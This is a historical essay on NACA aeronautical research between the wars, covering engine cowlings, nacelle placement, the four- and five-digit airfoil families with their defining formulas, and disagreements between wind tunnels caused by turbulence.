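Most large aircraft needed more than one engine, and on these the cowling at first gave less benefit than expected. When Langley fitted cowlings to all three engines of a Fokker transport, the one on the nose engine gave about the expected improvement, but the two under the wings gave none. The wing engines sat slightly below the wing in streamlined housings called nacelles. The gap between nacelle and wing widened towards the rear too quickly for the air to follow the surfaces smoothly. Filling the gap with sheet metal helped only a little.

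Weick's team then tested models of a cowled nacelle in 21 positions above, below and in the front edge of the wing, and measured lift, drag and propeller efficiency in each. The best position was in line with the wing, with the propeller well ahead of it. An uncovered engine there reduced the wing's maximum lift, but a covered one could raise it.

The NACA sent these results confidentially to the army, the navy and American manufacturers, which gave them a lead of several months over European firms. After 1932 nearly all American transports and bombers with radial engines on the wings, including the Douglas DC-3 and the Boeing B-17, followed the data. The data may have been more useful to designers than the original cowling, because an engine's position relative to the wing is easy to transfer to a new aircraft, whereas the cowling had to fit each engine and fuselage.

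### The Townend ring and the makers' own work

Hubert Townend of the NPL had meanwhile developed a simpler cover, a ring around the cylinders that left the front of the engine open. He published shortly before the NACA did. The two laboratories had apparently worked independently, but a dispute over priority led to patent suits that lasted into the 1930s. The NACA did not patent its own cowling, claiming only to have improved an old idea with better equipment. It also tested the ring. *Effect of the Angular Position of the Section of a Ring Cowling* (Gough, 1930) describes flight tests at Langley of an adjustable ring, which the staff could tilt through 26 degrees to find how the angle affected top speed.

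The best evidence that the full cowling was better comes from the Martin B-10 bomber, which first had Townend rings. George Lewis of the NACA urged the company to switch to the full cowling, and Hansen reports that the top speed then rose from 195 to 225 mph. At constant power, that gain would require cutting the whole aircraft's drag by about a third. That is a large reduction for a change of cowling, so other changes probably contributed.

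Manufacturers also made their own improvements. Some Lockheed engineers believed that the NACA had based its cowling on the one on their 1927 Vega, though Roland doubts that this was the company's official view, given its telegram. Other firms put adjustable flaps around the rear edge of the cowling to control how much air left it. Some simply enlarged the exit, and a few of them added enough drag to cancel the cowling's benefit.

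The pressure that pushes air through a cowling rises with the square of the airspeed, so the amount of air passing through a fixed opening rises in proportion to the airspeed. The power this uses is the pressure drop multiplied by the volume of air per second, so it rises with the cube of the airspeed. An exit large enough for a climb at 100 mph lets through twice as much air at 200 mph, and moving that air uses eight times the power, although the engine produces about the same heat. Flaps let the pilot open the exit for the climb and close it afterwards.

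### Theodorsen and the limits of testing

In 1931 Langley began a larger programme of research on how to improve the cowling. Manufacturers were starting to use engines with two rows of cylinders, one behind the other, which were harder to cool. The power-plant staff varied the size and spacing of the cooling fins, while another group tested small cowling models in a wind tunnel with a 7-by-10-foot test section. The Propeller Research Tunnel's staff were then to check both sets of results on a full-size engine.

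The full-size tests went wrong soon after they began in 1933. The tunnel reached only 100 mph, the climbing speed of an aircraft with the new engine, so the staff could not reproduce fast level flight. The baffles fitted loosely and let air slip past the cylinders. Worst of all, the drag readings varied in ways nobody could explain. In a 1934 paper for the Society of Automotive Engineers, Rex Beisel described a general suspicion among engineers that there was "something mysterious or unpredictable" about what made a cowling efficient.

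Theodore Theodorsen, a Norwegian-born physicist and engineer who ran a small research division at Langley, had already criticized this way of working. In a 1931 report on airfoil theory, he wrote, with unusual bluntness for an NACA report, that "a science can develop on a purely empirical basis for only a certain time". Once facts become numerous and complicated, he argued, engineers need a theory to organize them, and without one a laboratory tends to produce more results than theorists can digest or industry can use.

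Theodorsen was on the committee that reviewed the draft of the cowling results. Because air breaks away easily behind a blunt shape, he suspected that the nacelle's blunt rear end might be adding drag that had little to do with the cowling. He proposed a new series of full-size tests to find out where the air went and its pressure at each point, and Langley moved most of the cowling work to his division.

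His team replaced the real engine with a dummy with one electrically heated cylinder. They still varied the parts methodically, using more than a dozen nose shapes, about a dozen rear skirts and six propellers. But this time they measured pressures inside and outside the cowling, so they could calculate how much drag came from the cooling air and how much from the air flowing around the outside.

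According to Hansen, the measurements showed that the early NACA cowlings had cooled the engine by letting through far too much air. The cowling's outer shape made little further difference to drag. The big reductions in drag came from fitting baffles tightly against the cylinders and making the exit smaller, so that less air provided the same cooling. Engineers at the aircraft maker Vought had reached a similar conclusion earlier, while working on a two-row engine for Pratt & Whitney.

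Theodorsen's group also confirmed that a well-designed cowling could keep an engine cooler than leaving it uncowled. The cowled engine worked like a radiator in a duct, which Meredith was analysing at Farnborough at about the same time. Langley published the main reports between 1937 and 1939, nine years or more after Weick's note. Manufacturers had built many successful aircraft in the meantime without this explanation, but they had to work out the cooling of each one largely by trial.

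### What a manufacturer could ask for

The NACA gave manufacturers its technical reports free and generally released its findings to all of them at the same time. When a test produced immediately useful results, the NACA sent them the data before the formal report was ready. This advance data could be confidential and limited to American companies, as the nacelle results were. Göttingen, by contrast, had sold its collected results to anyone.

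The NACA was stricter with firms that wanted their own aircraft tested, and in the 1920s it usually refused them. Lewis and his colleagues argued that testing one prototype helped nobody else and took up a tunnel they needed for general research, and that they could not keep publicly funded results secret for one company. They sent the firms to private or university tunnels.

During the 1930s the NACA began to run tests for private firms when a tunnel was idle. The firm paid twice what the test cost the laboratory, and the NACA kept the firm's private information out of its publications. The price discouraged companies from using Langley as a cheap consultant.

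Manufacturers had little formal say in what Langley studied. In 1915 Franklin Roosevelt, then assistant secretary of the navy, advised that government members should control the NACA because private parties would have commercial interests, so the main committee had no seats for industry. People from companies sat on the aircraft materials committee and on many subcommittees, but never on the aerodynamics committee.

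Edward Warner, a former chief physicist at Langley, tried to change this in 1927. He suggested adding three or four people from industry to each of the main technical committees, and said he had seen no harm from having them on the materials committee. Lewis opposed the idea and prevailed, arguing that the committees would become unwieldy and that the seats could not be divided fairly among rival firms.

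### Seventy-two suggestions

The annual conferences were industry's most visible chance to influence the NACA's research programme. In 1926 the NACA sent 38 invitations. Ten years later the event lasted two days, with more than 300 people at each session. Guests travelled down Chesapeake Bay overnight by steamer, toured the wind tunnels in groups, and heard talks that the staff had rehearsed for weeks. In the afternoon they could propose research.

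At the 1935 conference the staff heard 72 suggestions. The NACA considered each one, and its replies to the Douglas Aircraft Company show how it sorted them:

- Douglas asked how an aircraft handles after one engine fails, and the NACA approved a new project on this.
- Questions about clearing an obstacle on take-off and about ice in carburettors fell under projects that already existed.
- The NACA declined to study how the slope of an airfield affects a taxiing aircraft, or to develop landing gear that would retract faster, because it considered both outside its functions.

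From 1926 to 1939 the conferences led to only 15 new research projects, including the cowling. Hansen gives two main reasons for the low number. Many suggestions were already covered by the broad titles of Langley's existing projects, and many others each concerned a problem with one company's aircraft.

The NACA also became less eager to hear suggestions. In 1931 Lewis told Langley to cut the time for them as much as possible and to collect them in writing. By 1939 Eastman Jacobs, who ran the airfoil tests, was recommending that the staff make at least "a pretense" of inviting ideas, since few guests would respond. By then the conferences served partly to impress congressmen and customers.

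Equal access also had weaknesses. Roland notes that larger companies could more easily afford to send people, who then heard results months before publication. Some also returned for more information. In 1934 a visitor from the aircraft maker Chance Vought spent six and a half hours with Weick and another engineer, John Stack. Langley's head of aerodynamics complained that the visitor wanted data for the aircraft his company was designing. By 1938 visitors needed a letter from the Washington office before the staff could give them unpublished technical information. One manufacturer's representative later recalled that he could not even watch the tests of his own company's equipment.

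### The price of a paper

The NACA cited the cowling when it asked for money. Congress had hesitated in 1928 to fund a wind tunnel big enough for whole aircraft, which would cost nearly $1 million. Lewis told the Bureau of the Budget that the cowling was the greatest single advance ever made in commercial aviation, and in 1929 Congress approved both the tunnel and a tank for testing seaplanes.

Such claims annoyed Frank Tichenor, the editor of *Aero Digest*. In December 1930 he wrote that Langley had not produced one research project of scientific value. He called the cowling a mere development of an existing idea and rated it below the Townend ring. In March 1932 he divided the NACA's spending for 1931, roughly $1.4 million, by the 13 technical papers it had produced, and wrote that each had cost more than $100,000.

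Tichenor's division is correct, but the result is a poor measure of the research's value. He charged the whole budget to 13 papers, although the staff also tested aircraft in flight, did research for the army and navy, and issued shorter notes such as Weick's. The number of papers is also a poor guide to what manufacturers received. The NACA itself estimated that the cowling alone would save $5 million a year. Even if the true saving was only a tenth of that, it was about 60 percent of the $836,700 that the NACA received in 1929.

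Tichenor's other complaint was harder to answer. The NACA had promised scientific research in its annual reports for ten years, and he asked whether it had one policy for obtaining money and another for running the laboratory. Warner, who by now edited the rival magazine *Aviation*, replied that research could have a practical aim and still be scientific. Elton Miller, Langley's head of aerodynamics, made the same point in a memorandum, but conceded that little of the work was fundamental. Warner, who was hardly neutral because he had joined the NACA's main committee in 1929, also told Lewis privately that 98 percent of the comments he had heard on Tichenor's attack were unfavourable.

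Hansen thinks the answer to Tichenor's question was yes. The NACA did high-quality engineering but described it to the public as science, because science was easier to sell. NACA leaders suspected that Max Munk, who worked for *Aero Digest* after leaving Langley, was supplying Tichenor with arguments. Tichenor's arguments resembled Theodorsen's own warning about tests without theory.

The greatest danger to the NACA came from President Hoover. He had presented it with the Collier Trophy in June 1930, but since the mid-1920s he had wanted to put it under the Department of Commerce. On 9 December 1932, after losing the election, he signed an order that would have abolished the NACA and given its work to the Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, as part of a plan to remove overlapping offices.

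Joseph Ames, the NACA's chairman, appointed a committee to examine the merger. Its dozen members, who included Orville Wright, Warner and the heads of army and navy aviation, strongly opposed it. Charles Lindbergh wrote in support of their position, arguing that aviation was developing too fast to risk disrupting the research. Ames had picked influential friends of the NACA, so their agreement is weak evidence that the merger was a bad idea. In January 1933 the Democrats in the House of Representatives voted to stop all of Hoover's mergers and left any reorganization to the new president, Franklin Roosevelt.

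The NACA had already survived a senator's 1920 proposal to divide it between the Bureau of Standards and the War Department, and years of campaigning against it by General Billy Mitchell, who wanted a separate air force. It also took care to stay on good terms with the people who controlled its budget. Roland describes a lodge on the river near Langley, built partly to give officials a reason to visit. The most frequent outside guest was Clifton Woodrum, the Virginia congressman whose subcommittee decided the NACA's funding.

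### Would the firms have done it themselves?

Economists have a general argument for funding such research publicly. Suppose a series of tests costs $100,000 and would save manufacturers a total of $300,000. A firm with a tenth of the market would save only $30,000 on its own aircraft. If rivals can copy the result without paying, the firm will not run the tests, even though the industry would come out $200,000 ahead. Once the result exists, letting another firm use it costs almost nothing, so publishing it for free produces the most benefit.

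A patent can let a firm charge its rivals for using an invention. But in 1917, with the NACA's encouragement, American aircraft makers formed a pool in which members could use one another's patents for a fixed fee. The pool ended a patent dispute that had threatened wartime production, but it also gave members less to gain from inventing something their rivals lacked.

The nacelle tests fit the economists' argument well. The result applied to every multi-engine aircraft, and anyone could see where a rival had placed the engines on a finished aircraft. A company that had paid to test all 21 positions would have lost its advantage as soon as its new model appeared. The outside of a cowling was just as easy to copy. No manufacturer had a tunnel large enough for the cowling tests, and a single firm could not have kept one busy with its own designs.

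Vought and Pratt & Whitney, however, worked out better baffles before Theodorsen did, because they stood to gain directly. They had an engine to sell that would not cool well without them, and the baffles were hidden inside the cowling. Townend worked for a government laboratory, though not the NACA, so his ring is not another example of industry solving a problem on its own.

The argument also doesn't cover many of the suggestions made at the conferences. A company with a problem on one aircraft would have kept most of the benefit of solving it, so it had a reason to pay for the work itself. The NACA's practice broadly fit this, since it gave away results that many firms could use and charged double for tests that served only one firm.

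## The four- and five-digit airfoil families, 1929 to 1939

Every aeroplane needs a wing, so airfoil data were useful to even more manufacturers than the cowling was. In November 1933 the NACA published Report 460, *The Characteristics of 78 Related Airfoil Sections* by Jacobs, Ward and Pinkerton, which gave results from tests in the rebuilt variable-density tunnel. The NACA's 1921 digest had collected more than 200 unrelated airfoils, but most of those in Report 460 belonged to a single family, and a designer could calculate the shape of any member from its four-digit number.

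### One thickness curve from two good airfoils

Jacobs and his colleagues treated an airfoil as a mean line, which runs midway between the two surfaces, with thickness added on either side. Thickness matters most for the structure, because a deep wing has room for a deep spar, the beam that carries the load along the span. The mean line largely determines the angle at which the wing produces no lift and how strongly it tends to pitch.

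NACA engineers based the thickness distribution on two airfoils that already worked well, the Göttingen 398 and the Clark Y. When they straightened the mean lines and scaled both airfoils to the same maximum thickness, the shapes were nearly alike. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because Clark had taken his thickness distribution from a Göttingen airfoil.

They then fitted a formula to the shape. If x is the distance from the leading edge and t is the maximum thickness, both as fractions of the chord, each surface lies at this distance from the mean line:

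y_t = (t/0.20)(0.2969√x − 0.1260x − 0.3516x² + 0.2843x³ − 0.1015x⁴)

The five constants come from five conditions on a section 20 percent thick. Its half-thickness is 10 percent of the chord at x = 0.3, where the curve is level. The half-thickness is 7.8 percent at x = 0.1 and 0.2 percent at the trailing edge, where the slope is −0.234. The square-root term makes the nose round.

The mean lines of common airfoils differed too much for the same treatment, so the team simply chose two parabolas that meet at the highest point. With a camber of m at a distance p from the leading edge, the height of the mean line is

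y_c = (m/p²)(2px − x²) ahead of p

y_c = [m/(1 − p)²](1 − 2p + 2px − x²) behind p

A four-digit airfoil's number gives m, p and t. In NACA 2412, the first digit gives a maximum camber (m) of 2 percent of the chord, the second puts that maximum (p) four tenths of the chord from the leading edge, and the last two give a maximum thickness (t) of 12 percent of the chord. A symmetrical section has no camber, so its number begins with two zeros, as in NACA 0012.

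At 30 percent of the chord, the bracket in the thickness formula equals 0.100, so the half-thickness of NACA 2412 is 0.6 × 0.100, or 6.0 percent of the chord. The mean line is (0.02/0.16)(0.24 − 0.09), or about 1.9 percent, above the chord line. The draughtsman measures the thickness at right angles to the mean line, but the line slopes by only 1.4 degrees here, so adding and subtracting the half-thickness vertically introduces little error. This puts the upper surface about 7.9 percent of the chord above the chord line and the lower surface about 4.1 percent below it. On a wing with a 2-metre chord, these distances are 15.7 cm and 8.2 cm.

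### Sixty-eight sections out of 133

The plan combined seven thicknesses, from 6 to 25 percent, with either a straight mean line or a camber of 2, 4 or 6 percent at any of six positions. The team built 68 of the 133 possible sections. They tested nearly every thickness from 6 to 21 percent with the camber at 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 of the chord, but only sections 12 percent thick with the camber at 0.2, 0.6 or 0.7. A designer who wanted a thicker section with its camber at 0.2 had to assume that thickness had much the same effect there as it did farther back.

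The team tested the tunnel's standard models at about 20 atmospheres and a Reynolds number of about 3 million. Hansen's NASA history dates the family to August 1929, but Jacobs and colleagues report that the tests ran from April 1931 to February 1932. The earlier date may refer to the design of the shapes.

The team first tested groups that shared a mean line and differed in thickness, then all the sections of 12 percent thickness together, so any gradual change in the tunnel would have had little effect on the most important comparisons. They also tested one airfoil about 25 times during the programme to see how much the readings varied. Hard particles in the compressed air had pitted the leading edges of some early models, so the team repeated many of those tests.

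Repeated tests gave estimated error limits of +0.01 and −0.03 for the maximum lift coefficient. These limits can be read to mean that a measured value might be 0.01 too low or 0.03 too high, or the reverse. Under either reading, a difference of 0.02 gave a designer no reason to prefer one section to another.

### What the tests found

The pitching moment coefficient is the wing's turning moment divided by ½ρV², the wing area and the chord. A negative value means that the nose tends to drop. These are ten of the results:

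| Section | Maximum C_L | Minimum profile C_D | Moment coefficient at zero lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0006 | 0.88 | 0.0065 | −0.002 |
| 0012 | 1.53 | 0.0083 | −0.002 |
| 0018 | 1.49 | 0.0108 | −0.002 |
| 2406 | 1.01 | 0.0070 | −0.039 |
| 2412 | 1.62 | 0.0085 | −0.044 |
| 2418 | 1.43 | 0.0112 | −0.037 |
| 4412 | 1.65 | 0.0092 | −0.089 |
| 6412 | 1.67 | 0.0104 | −0.132 |
| 6212 | 1.75 | 0.0101 | −0.087 |
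| 6712 | 1.95 | 0.0126 | −0.206 |

Maximum lift was highest for sections between about 9 and 15 percent thick, while drag rose steadily with thickness. A symmetrical section 6 percent thick had little more than half the maximum lift of one 12 percent thick.

Increasing the camber from 2 to 6 percent of the chord, with the point of maximum camber at 0.4 of the chord, raised the maximum lift coefficient by only 0.05. It also increased drag by 22 percent and tripled the pitching moment.

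Moving the camber far back gave the highest lift in the family, but it also produced a large nose-down moment. On the 20-square-metre wing of the earlier example, with a 2-metre chord and a speed of 40 metres per second, NACA 6712 would produce a moment of about 8,100 newton-metres. A tail 5 metres behind the wing would have to push down with about 1,600 newtons to balance it, more than a quarter of the aircraft's weight. With NACA 2412, the tail would have to push down with only about 350 newtons.

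The ten airfoils outside the family tested other changes. Cutting the nose radius of NACA 0012 to a quarter reduced its maximum lift from 1.53 to 1.03, while making the nose blunter hardly changed it. Two more sections, with 2 percent camber and 12 percent thickness, had mean lines that curved up towards the trailing edge. Munk had used this shape, called reflex, to steady the centre of pressure. The two sections had almost no pitching moment, but their maximum lifts were only 1.47 and 1.53, compared with 1.62 for NACA 2412.

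The team also sorted the sections by how suddenly they lost lift at the stall. Moderately thick sections with little camber lost it most suddenly. Some of these had among the best ratios of maximum lift to minimum drag, so a designer who chose by that ratio alone could end up with an abrupt stall.

Thin-airfoil theory could predict some of these results. The measured angles of zero lift were 75 to 100 percent of the theoretical values, and the measured moments of normally shaped sections were 64 to 87 percent. An appendix to Report 460 collected the theory's results, which had been scattered among several papers in forms that were hard to apply. An engineer could use its table of multipliers to find the angle of zero lift and the moment by drawing a graph, even for a mean line with no formula.

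### What a thicker root costs

A wing has to resist the most bending where it joins the fuselage, so a designer can save weight by making it thicker there. Report 460 lists the thickness of each section at 15 and 65 percent of the chord, roughly where a wing's two spars go. At the front position, the thickness is 10.7 percent of the chord for NACA 2412 and 16.1 percent for NACA 2418. With a 2-metre chord, the front spar can be about 21 cm deep in NACA 2412 and 32 cm deep in NACA 2418.

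Bending squeezes one edge of a spar and stretches the other. The force in each edge is the bending moment divided by the distance between the edges. The same bending moment therefore produces a third less force in the edges of the deeper spar, so they can be about a third lighter at the root.

The cost in drag follows from a formula that Jacobs and colleagues fitted to their measurements:

minimum C_D = k + 0.0056 + 0.01t + 0.1t²

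where k is a small addition for camber. A wing 12 percent thick throughout has a minimum of k + 0.0082. If the thickness instead grows evenly from 12 percent at the tips to 18 percent at the root, the average over a rectangular wing is k + 0.0094. On 20 square metres at 40 metres per second, the difference is about 22 newtons of drag, which takes about 1.2 horsepower to overcome.

A lighter wing saves some drag because induced drag varies with the square of the weight. At an aspect ratio of 5, the 600 kg aircraft has about 113 newtons of induced drag at this speed. The thicker root would have to save 63 kg to offset the drag it adds, far more than a designer could expect from the spars of so small an aircraft. At 25 metres per second, a plausible climbing speed, it would have to save only about 9 kg. The true figure would be somewhat higher because the drag of thick sections grows faster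 at high lift.

The designer gains much more if the deeper wing needs no external bracing. A round wire 5 millimetres thick has a drag of about 6 newtons per metre at 40 metres per second, so removing 4 metres of it saves about 24 newtons, enough to offset the added drag of the thicker root. The landing speed may rise a little, since NACA 2418 has a lower maximum lift than NACA 2412.

The NACA later corrected its tunnel data and revised the drag formula, which reduces the penalty in this example from 22 to about 18 newtons. The designer would have made the same decision with either figure.

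### Moving the camber forward

Report 460 left one promising direction open. Maximum lift also rose when the camber moved forward of 0.3, and these sections did not have the large pitching moments of those with the camber far back. The original parabolas did not work well for camber very near the nose, however. In 1935 Jacobs and Pinkerton, in *Tests in the Variable-Density Wind Tunnel of Related Airfoils*, introduced a new mean line. Its curvature falls steadily from the nose to zero at a point r, just behind the highest point, and the rest of the line is straight:

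y_c = (K/6)[x³ − 3rx² + r²(3 − r)x] ahead of r

y_c = (K/6)r³(1 − x) behind r

For example, an r of 0.2025 and a K of 15.957 give a maximum camber of 1.8 percent, located 15 percent of the way back. Jacobs and Pinkerton chose K for each position so that, in theory, the air would meet the nose smoothly at a lift coefficient of 0.3, a typical value for fast flight.

They made ten models, all 12 percent thick, with the maximum camber at 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent of the chord. Five had the simple mean line and five had a reflexed version. One reflexed model had the wrong shape because of an error in deriving it, so they published results for nine.

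The names of the new sections needed five digits. In NACA 23012, the 2 indicates the relative amount of camber, the 30 identifies the mean line, and the 12 gives the thickness. Public Domain Aeronautical Software, a site that distributes old NACA programs, defines the first three digits more exactly. The first is two thirds of the design lift coefficient in tenths, so 2 stands for 0.3. The second is twice the position of the camber in tenths of the chord, so 3 stands for 0.15. The third is 0 for a simple mean line and, in the NACA's system, 1 for a reflexed one.

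Jacobs and Pinkerton isolated the effect of the mean line's shape by comparing NACA 24012 with NACA 2212. Both are 12 percent thick and have about 2 percent camber a fifth of the way back. They had approximately the same lift and drag, but NACA 24012 had a much smaller pitching moment, so a designer could now have both high lift and a small moment. The reflexed sections had almost no pitching moment but again lost maximum lift.

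The best camber position was uncertain at first, because the 1935 report gave NACA 21012 a maximum lift coefficient of 1.62. This suggested that moving the camber from 15 percent to 5 percent did not reduce maximum lift. Jacobs, Pinkerton and Greenberg (1937) corrected the figure to 1.52 in *Tests of Related Forward-Camber Airfoils in the Variable-Density Wind Tunnel* and settled on 15 percent for sections of moderate thickness.

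### A wing from Chance Vought

The NACA announced NACA 23012 at its conference for manufacturers in May 1934, under the provisional name A-312. The navy's Bureau of Aeronautics then asked for a test of the airfoil in Langley's full-scale tunnel, which could hold a whole aircraft. The aircraft maker Chance Vought built a wing for the test, with a span of 36 feet and a chord of 6 feet. The wing had a wooden frame covered in sheet aluminium.

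In *Characteristics of the N.A.C.A. 23012 Airfoil*, Jacobs and Clay compared the 23012 wing with a Clark Y wing tested in the same tunnel. The wings' maximum lift differed by little more than the experimental error, although the 23012's was slightly higher at Reynolds numbers above 3 million. The 23012 had definitely lower drag, and its pitching moment was only about 9 percent of the Clark Y's.

They judged it better than the Clark Y in every respect except that its lift fell more sharply just beyond the maximum. If one side of the wing stalls before the other, a sudden loss of lift can roll the aircraft into a spin before the pilot reacts.

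NACA 2212 came closer to matching NACA 23012 than the Clark Y did. In the variable-density tunnel, the ratio of maximum lift to minimum drag was 217 for NACA 23012 and 210 for NACA 2212, an advantage of only 3 percent. The main gain was again a smaller pitching moment. A designer who switched from a good four-digit section would get a smaller load on the tail and less twisting of the wing, but hardly any more speed.

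### Choosing from the families

The NACA issued preliminary notes on groups of four-digit sections in 1931 and 1932, so manufacturers did not have to wait for the formal reports. When the NACA received several requests for data on other thicknesses of NACA 23012, especially for tapered wings, it published Jacobs and Pinkerton (1936), *Tests of N.A.C.A. Airfoils in the Variable-Density Wind Tunnel. Series 230*, which covered six sections from 6 to 21 percent thick.

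The 1937 report by Jacobs and colleagues explained how to choose among these sections. Its main criterion was the speed-range index, the maximum lift coefficient divided by the drag coefficient at cruising speed. A high index means a high cruising speed for a given landing speed.

The best section depended on how the aircraft would fly. At minimum drag, the 230 sections were best for thicknesses near the optimum. An aircraft that flies high, flies far or carries a lot of weight per square metre of wing may cruise at a higher lift coefficient. At a lift coefficient of 0.6, the more cambered 430 sections were better at every thickness tested.

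A split flap, a plate under the rear of the wing that the pilot lowers for landing, adds more lift to a thick section than to a thin one. Fitting one raised the best thickness for the 230 series from about 9 to 11 percent. For most purposes, the 1937 report recommended a camber of 2 to 4 percent and a thickness slightly above the aerodynamic optimum, to allow for the structure. It advised designers of small aircraft to correct the data to their own, lower Reynolds numbers first, because more camber is best at those numbers.

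Hansen calls Report 460 "a designer's bible" and includes the DC-3 and the B-17 among the aircraft whose wings came from it. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Airfoils* adds the P-38 fighter. Neither gives the section numbers, so they do not show whether the manufacturers used the tested sections exactly or adapted them. The Commission does identify NACA 23012 on the Beechcraft Bonanza, a light aircraft, and says that some light aeroplanes still used NACA 2412 more than half a century after the report. An article in the American magazine *Flying* calls the 23000 series "probably the most widely used airfoil in history", but gives no count.

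### What four digits could carry

Langley had previously numbered its airfoils in the order it tested them, as M-1, M-2 and so on. According to Hansen, the team modelled the new code on the numbers that identify steel alloys. An engineer who read "NACA 2415" could picture the section, calculate its coordinates and find its curves in the report. Building an R.A.F. section required the table of coordinates as well as the name.

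The code also covered sections that nobody had tested. A designer could draw NACA 2414 from the formulas and use results for its neighbours, NACA 2412 and NACA 2415, to estimate a maximum lift coefficient of about 1.57 and a minimum drag coefficient of about 0.0094. This was especially useful for tapered wings, whose thickness changes continuously from root to tip. *Aerodynamic characteristics of a large number of airfoils tested in the variable-density wind tunnel* (Pinkerton and Greenberg, 1938) reissued the main results of Report 460 with those for many unrelated airfoils, in a form that let designers compare the family with older sections.

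But interpolation worked only within the range of shapes the team had chosen. The formulas produced smooth curves that resembled successful airfoils, but did not come from a calculation of the flow. The air in the tests also moved at only about 75 km/h, so the data did not show how the airfoils would behave near the speed of sound.

The largest omission was the position of maximum thickness, which was 30 percent of the chord in every section of the main family because the Göttingen 398 and the Clark Y were thickest near there. A few sections with the thickest point farther back performed worse in the 1937 tests, but those tests took place in a turbulent airstream, which makes it hard to keep a boundary layer smooth. The NACA's later laminar-flow sections had low drag partly because their thickest point was farther back.

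## Why wind tunnels disagreed, 1912 to 1939

The turbulent airstream that made the NACA's 1937 results hard to interpret was part of an older problem. In 1912 Ludwig Prandtl's staff at Göttingen compared their figures for the drag of spheres with those from Gustave Eiffel's tunnel in Paris. The figures differed by a factor of two or more, even though a sphere is about the simplest model to test.

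### How a wire reduced the drag of a sphere

Eiffel and the Göttingen laboratory measured different drag coefficients for a sphere because the coefficient drops suddenly at a critical air speed, which the Göttingen tunnel was too slow to reach. The Göttingen staff first supposed that Eiffel had left out a factor of 2 in his calculations. As Eckert recounts in his history of Prandtl's work, the charge provoked Eiffel into running new tests, which revealed the drop. He found no mistake in his arithmetic.

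A sphere 20 centimetres across has a Reynolds number of about 137,000 at 10 metres per second, the speed of the first Göttingen tunnel, and about 438,000 at 32 metres per second, the speed of Eiffel's second tunnel. A smooth sphere's drag coefficient usually drops from about 0.45 to 0.2 or less somewhere between these two Reynolds numbers. Near the speed where the drop occurs, a faster stream can therefore push on the sphere with less force than a slower one.

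Prandtl's group fitted a nozzle to their tunnel to raise its speed, confirmed the drop in drag, and explained it with the boundary layer. A laminar layer separates from the surface of a sphere early and leaves a wide wake. A turbulent layer mixes with the faster air around it, so it follows the surface farther before separating. The narrower wake reduces drag by much more than the turbulent layer's extra friction adds.

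In 1914 Prandtl tested this explanation by fixing a thin wire around a sphere to make the boundary layer turbulent. The drag fell, even though the air speed had not changed and a wire on the surface would normally be expected to add drag. Smoke in the stream showed that the wake had shrunk. Neither an error in Eiffel's calculations nor a difference between the two laboratories' balances could have explained the result.

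### Using a sphere to measure turbulence

Disturbances in the airstream can have the same effect as the wire. They make the boundary layer turbulent at a lower speed, so the sphere's drag drops at a lower Reynolds number. A laboratory can therefore use a smooth sphere to measure how turbulent its tunnel is. If the drop comes at a Reynolds number of 390,000 in still air but at 150,000 in the tunnel, the ratio is 2.6, compared with 1 for a tunnel with no turbulence.

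Hugh Dryden's group at the US National Bureau of Standards compared wind tunnel tests on spheres and airship models with direct measurements of fluctuations in the airstream. Dryden concluded that the size of the fluctuations mattered, rather than their frequency, according to Eckert (2017) in *A Kind of Boundary-Layer 'Flutter'*. Physicists were developing instruments for such measurements between the wars, as Eckert (2018) describes in *Turbulence Research in the 1920s and 1930s between Mathematics, Physics, and Engineering*. One was the hot wire, a fine heated filament that cools faster when the air speeds up.

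A single ratio from a sphere was only a rough guide to a wing, where turbulence has two opposite effects. At small angles the air follows the surface anyway, so an early change to a turbulent layer mainly adds friction, and the measured drag is too high. At large angles the turbulent layer can delay the stall, as it delays separation on the sphere, and the measured lift may be too high. A designer who trusted such a test might underestimate both the aircraft's speed in level flight and its minimum landing speed.

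### The same model in different tunnels

When laboratories test the same model, such as an R.A.F. 15 wing, in several tunnels, differences in the results come from the stream, the walls, the supports and the balance, not from the model's shape. Laboratories that tested the same models at the same Reynolds number still got different results, which Eckert attributes to different levels of turbulence in their tunnels. This was awkward for the NACA, which had built the variable-density tunnel to match the Reynolds numbers of full-size wings.

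The walls were another source of disagreement, but engineers could calculate their effect. Prandtl had used a mirror image of the wing to work out how the ground reduces induced drag, and images of the wing beyond the tunnel walls give a similar result. In a closed round tunnel, the walls limit the downward movement of the air behind the wing, so the drag reading is too low. The engineer has to add approximately

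ΔC_D = C_L²·S/(8F)

where S is the area of the model and F is the cross-sectional area of the stream. In an open jet, the air can move downwards too easily, and the engineer subtracts the same amount.

The standard model in the variable-density tunnel was 30 inches by 5 inches, in a stream 5 feet across, so the ratio of wing area to stream area, S/F, was about 0.053. At a lift coefficient of 1, the correction to the drag coefficient is 0.0066, an eighth of the model's induced drag. Without it, a closed tunnel and an open jet of this size would give drag coefficients about 0.013 apart for the same wing. The correction is zero at zero lift, so it could not explain why laboratories disagreed about minimum drag.

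Turbulence in a tunnel turned out to differ from turbulence in the open air, so tests in a turbulent stream did not reliably reproduce flight conditions. Some engineers had been reassured that the boundary layer on a full-size wing would be mostly turbulent anyway. Engineers at Langley had even thought the turbulence in the variable-density tunnel might be useful, because it produced the kind of boundary layer they expected on ordinary wings with fairly rough surfaces.

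In the 1930s engineers had no accepted way to calculate where the boundary layer on a model would become turbulent, because researchers disagreed about the cause. They corrected their tunnels by comparing test results instead. Walter Tollmien of Göttingen had calculated in 1929 that a laminar boundary layer can be unstable by itself, so that tiny waves in it grow. The British physicist Geoffrey Taylor and Dryden thought that outside disturbances caused the turbulence. Tunnel tests seemed to support them, since turbulence began earlier in rougher streams, and Taylor told a congress in 1938 that "the experimental evidence is against the instability theory". During the Second World War, Dryden's colleagues found the predicted waves in a tunnel with very little turbulence. Ordinary tunnels had disturbed the air too much for anyone to see them.

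### The Full-Scale Tunnel against the variable-density tunnel

Hansen blames the variable-density tunnel's turbulence on its compact return passages, an airstream that narrowed too little before reaching the model, and a cheap motor whose speed fluctuated. Langley's chief physicist, Frederick Norton, had warned in April 1921 that the tunnel would not have enough room to turn the air smoothly. Rebuilding the tunnel after the 1927 fire did not fix the problem, and Eastman Jacobs eventually told his superiors that its basic design made a steady, uniform airstream impossible.

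Langley's Full-Scale Tunnel, completed in May 1931, allowed the staff to check results from the variable-density tunnel. Its airstream was 60 feet wide and 30 feet high. Early tests suggested that the air was smooth enough for designers to ignore its turbulence. The staff then tested several large wings, including some from the four-digit family, and found that drag rose much more slowly with thickness than it had in the variable-density tunnel.

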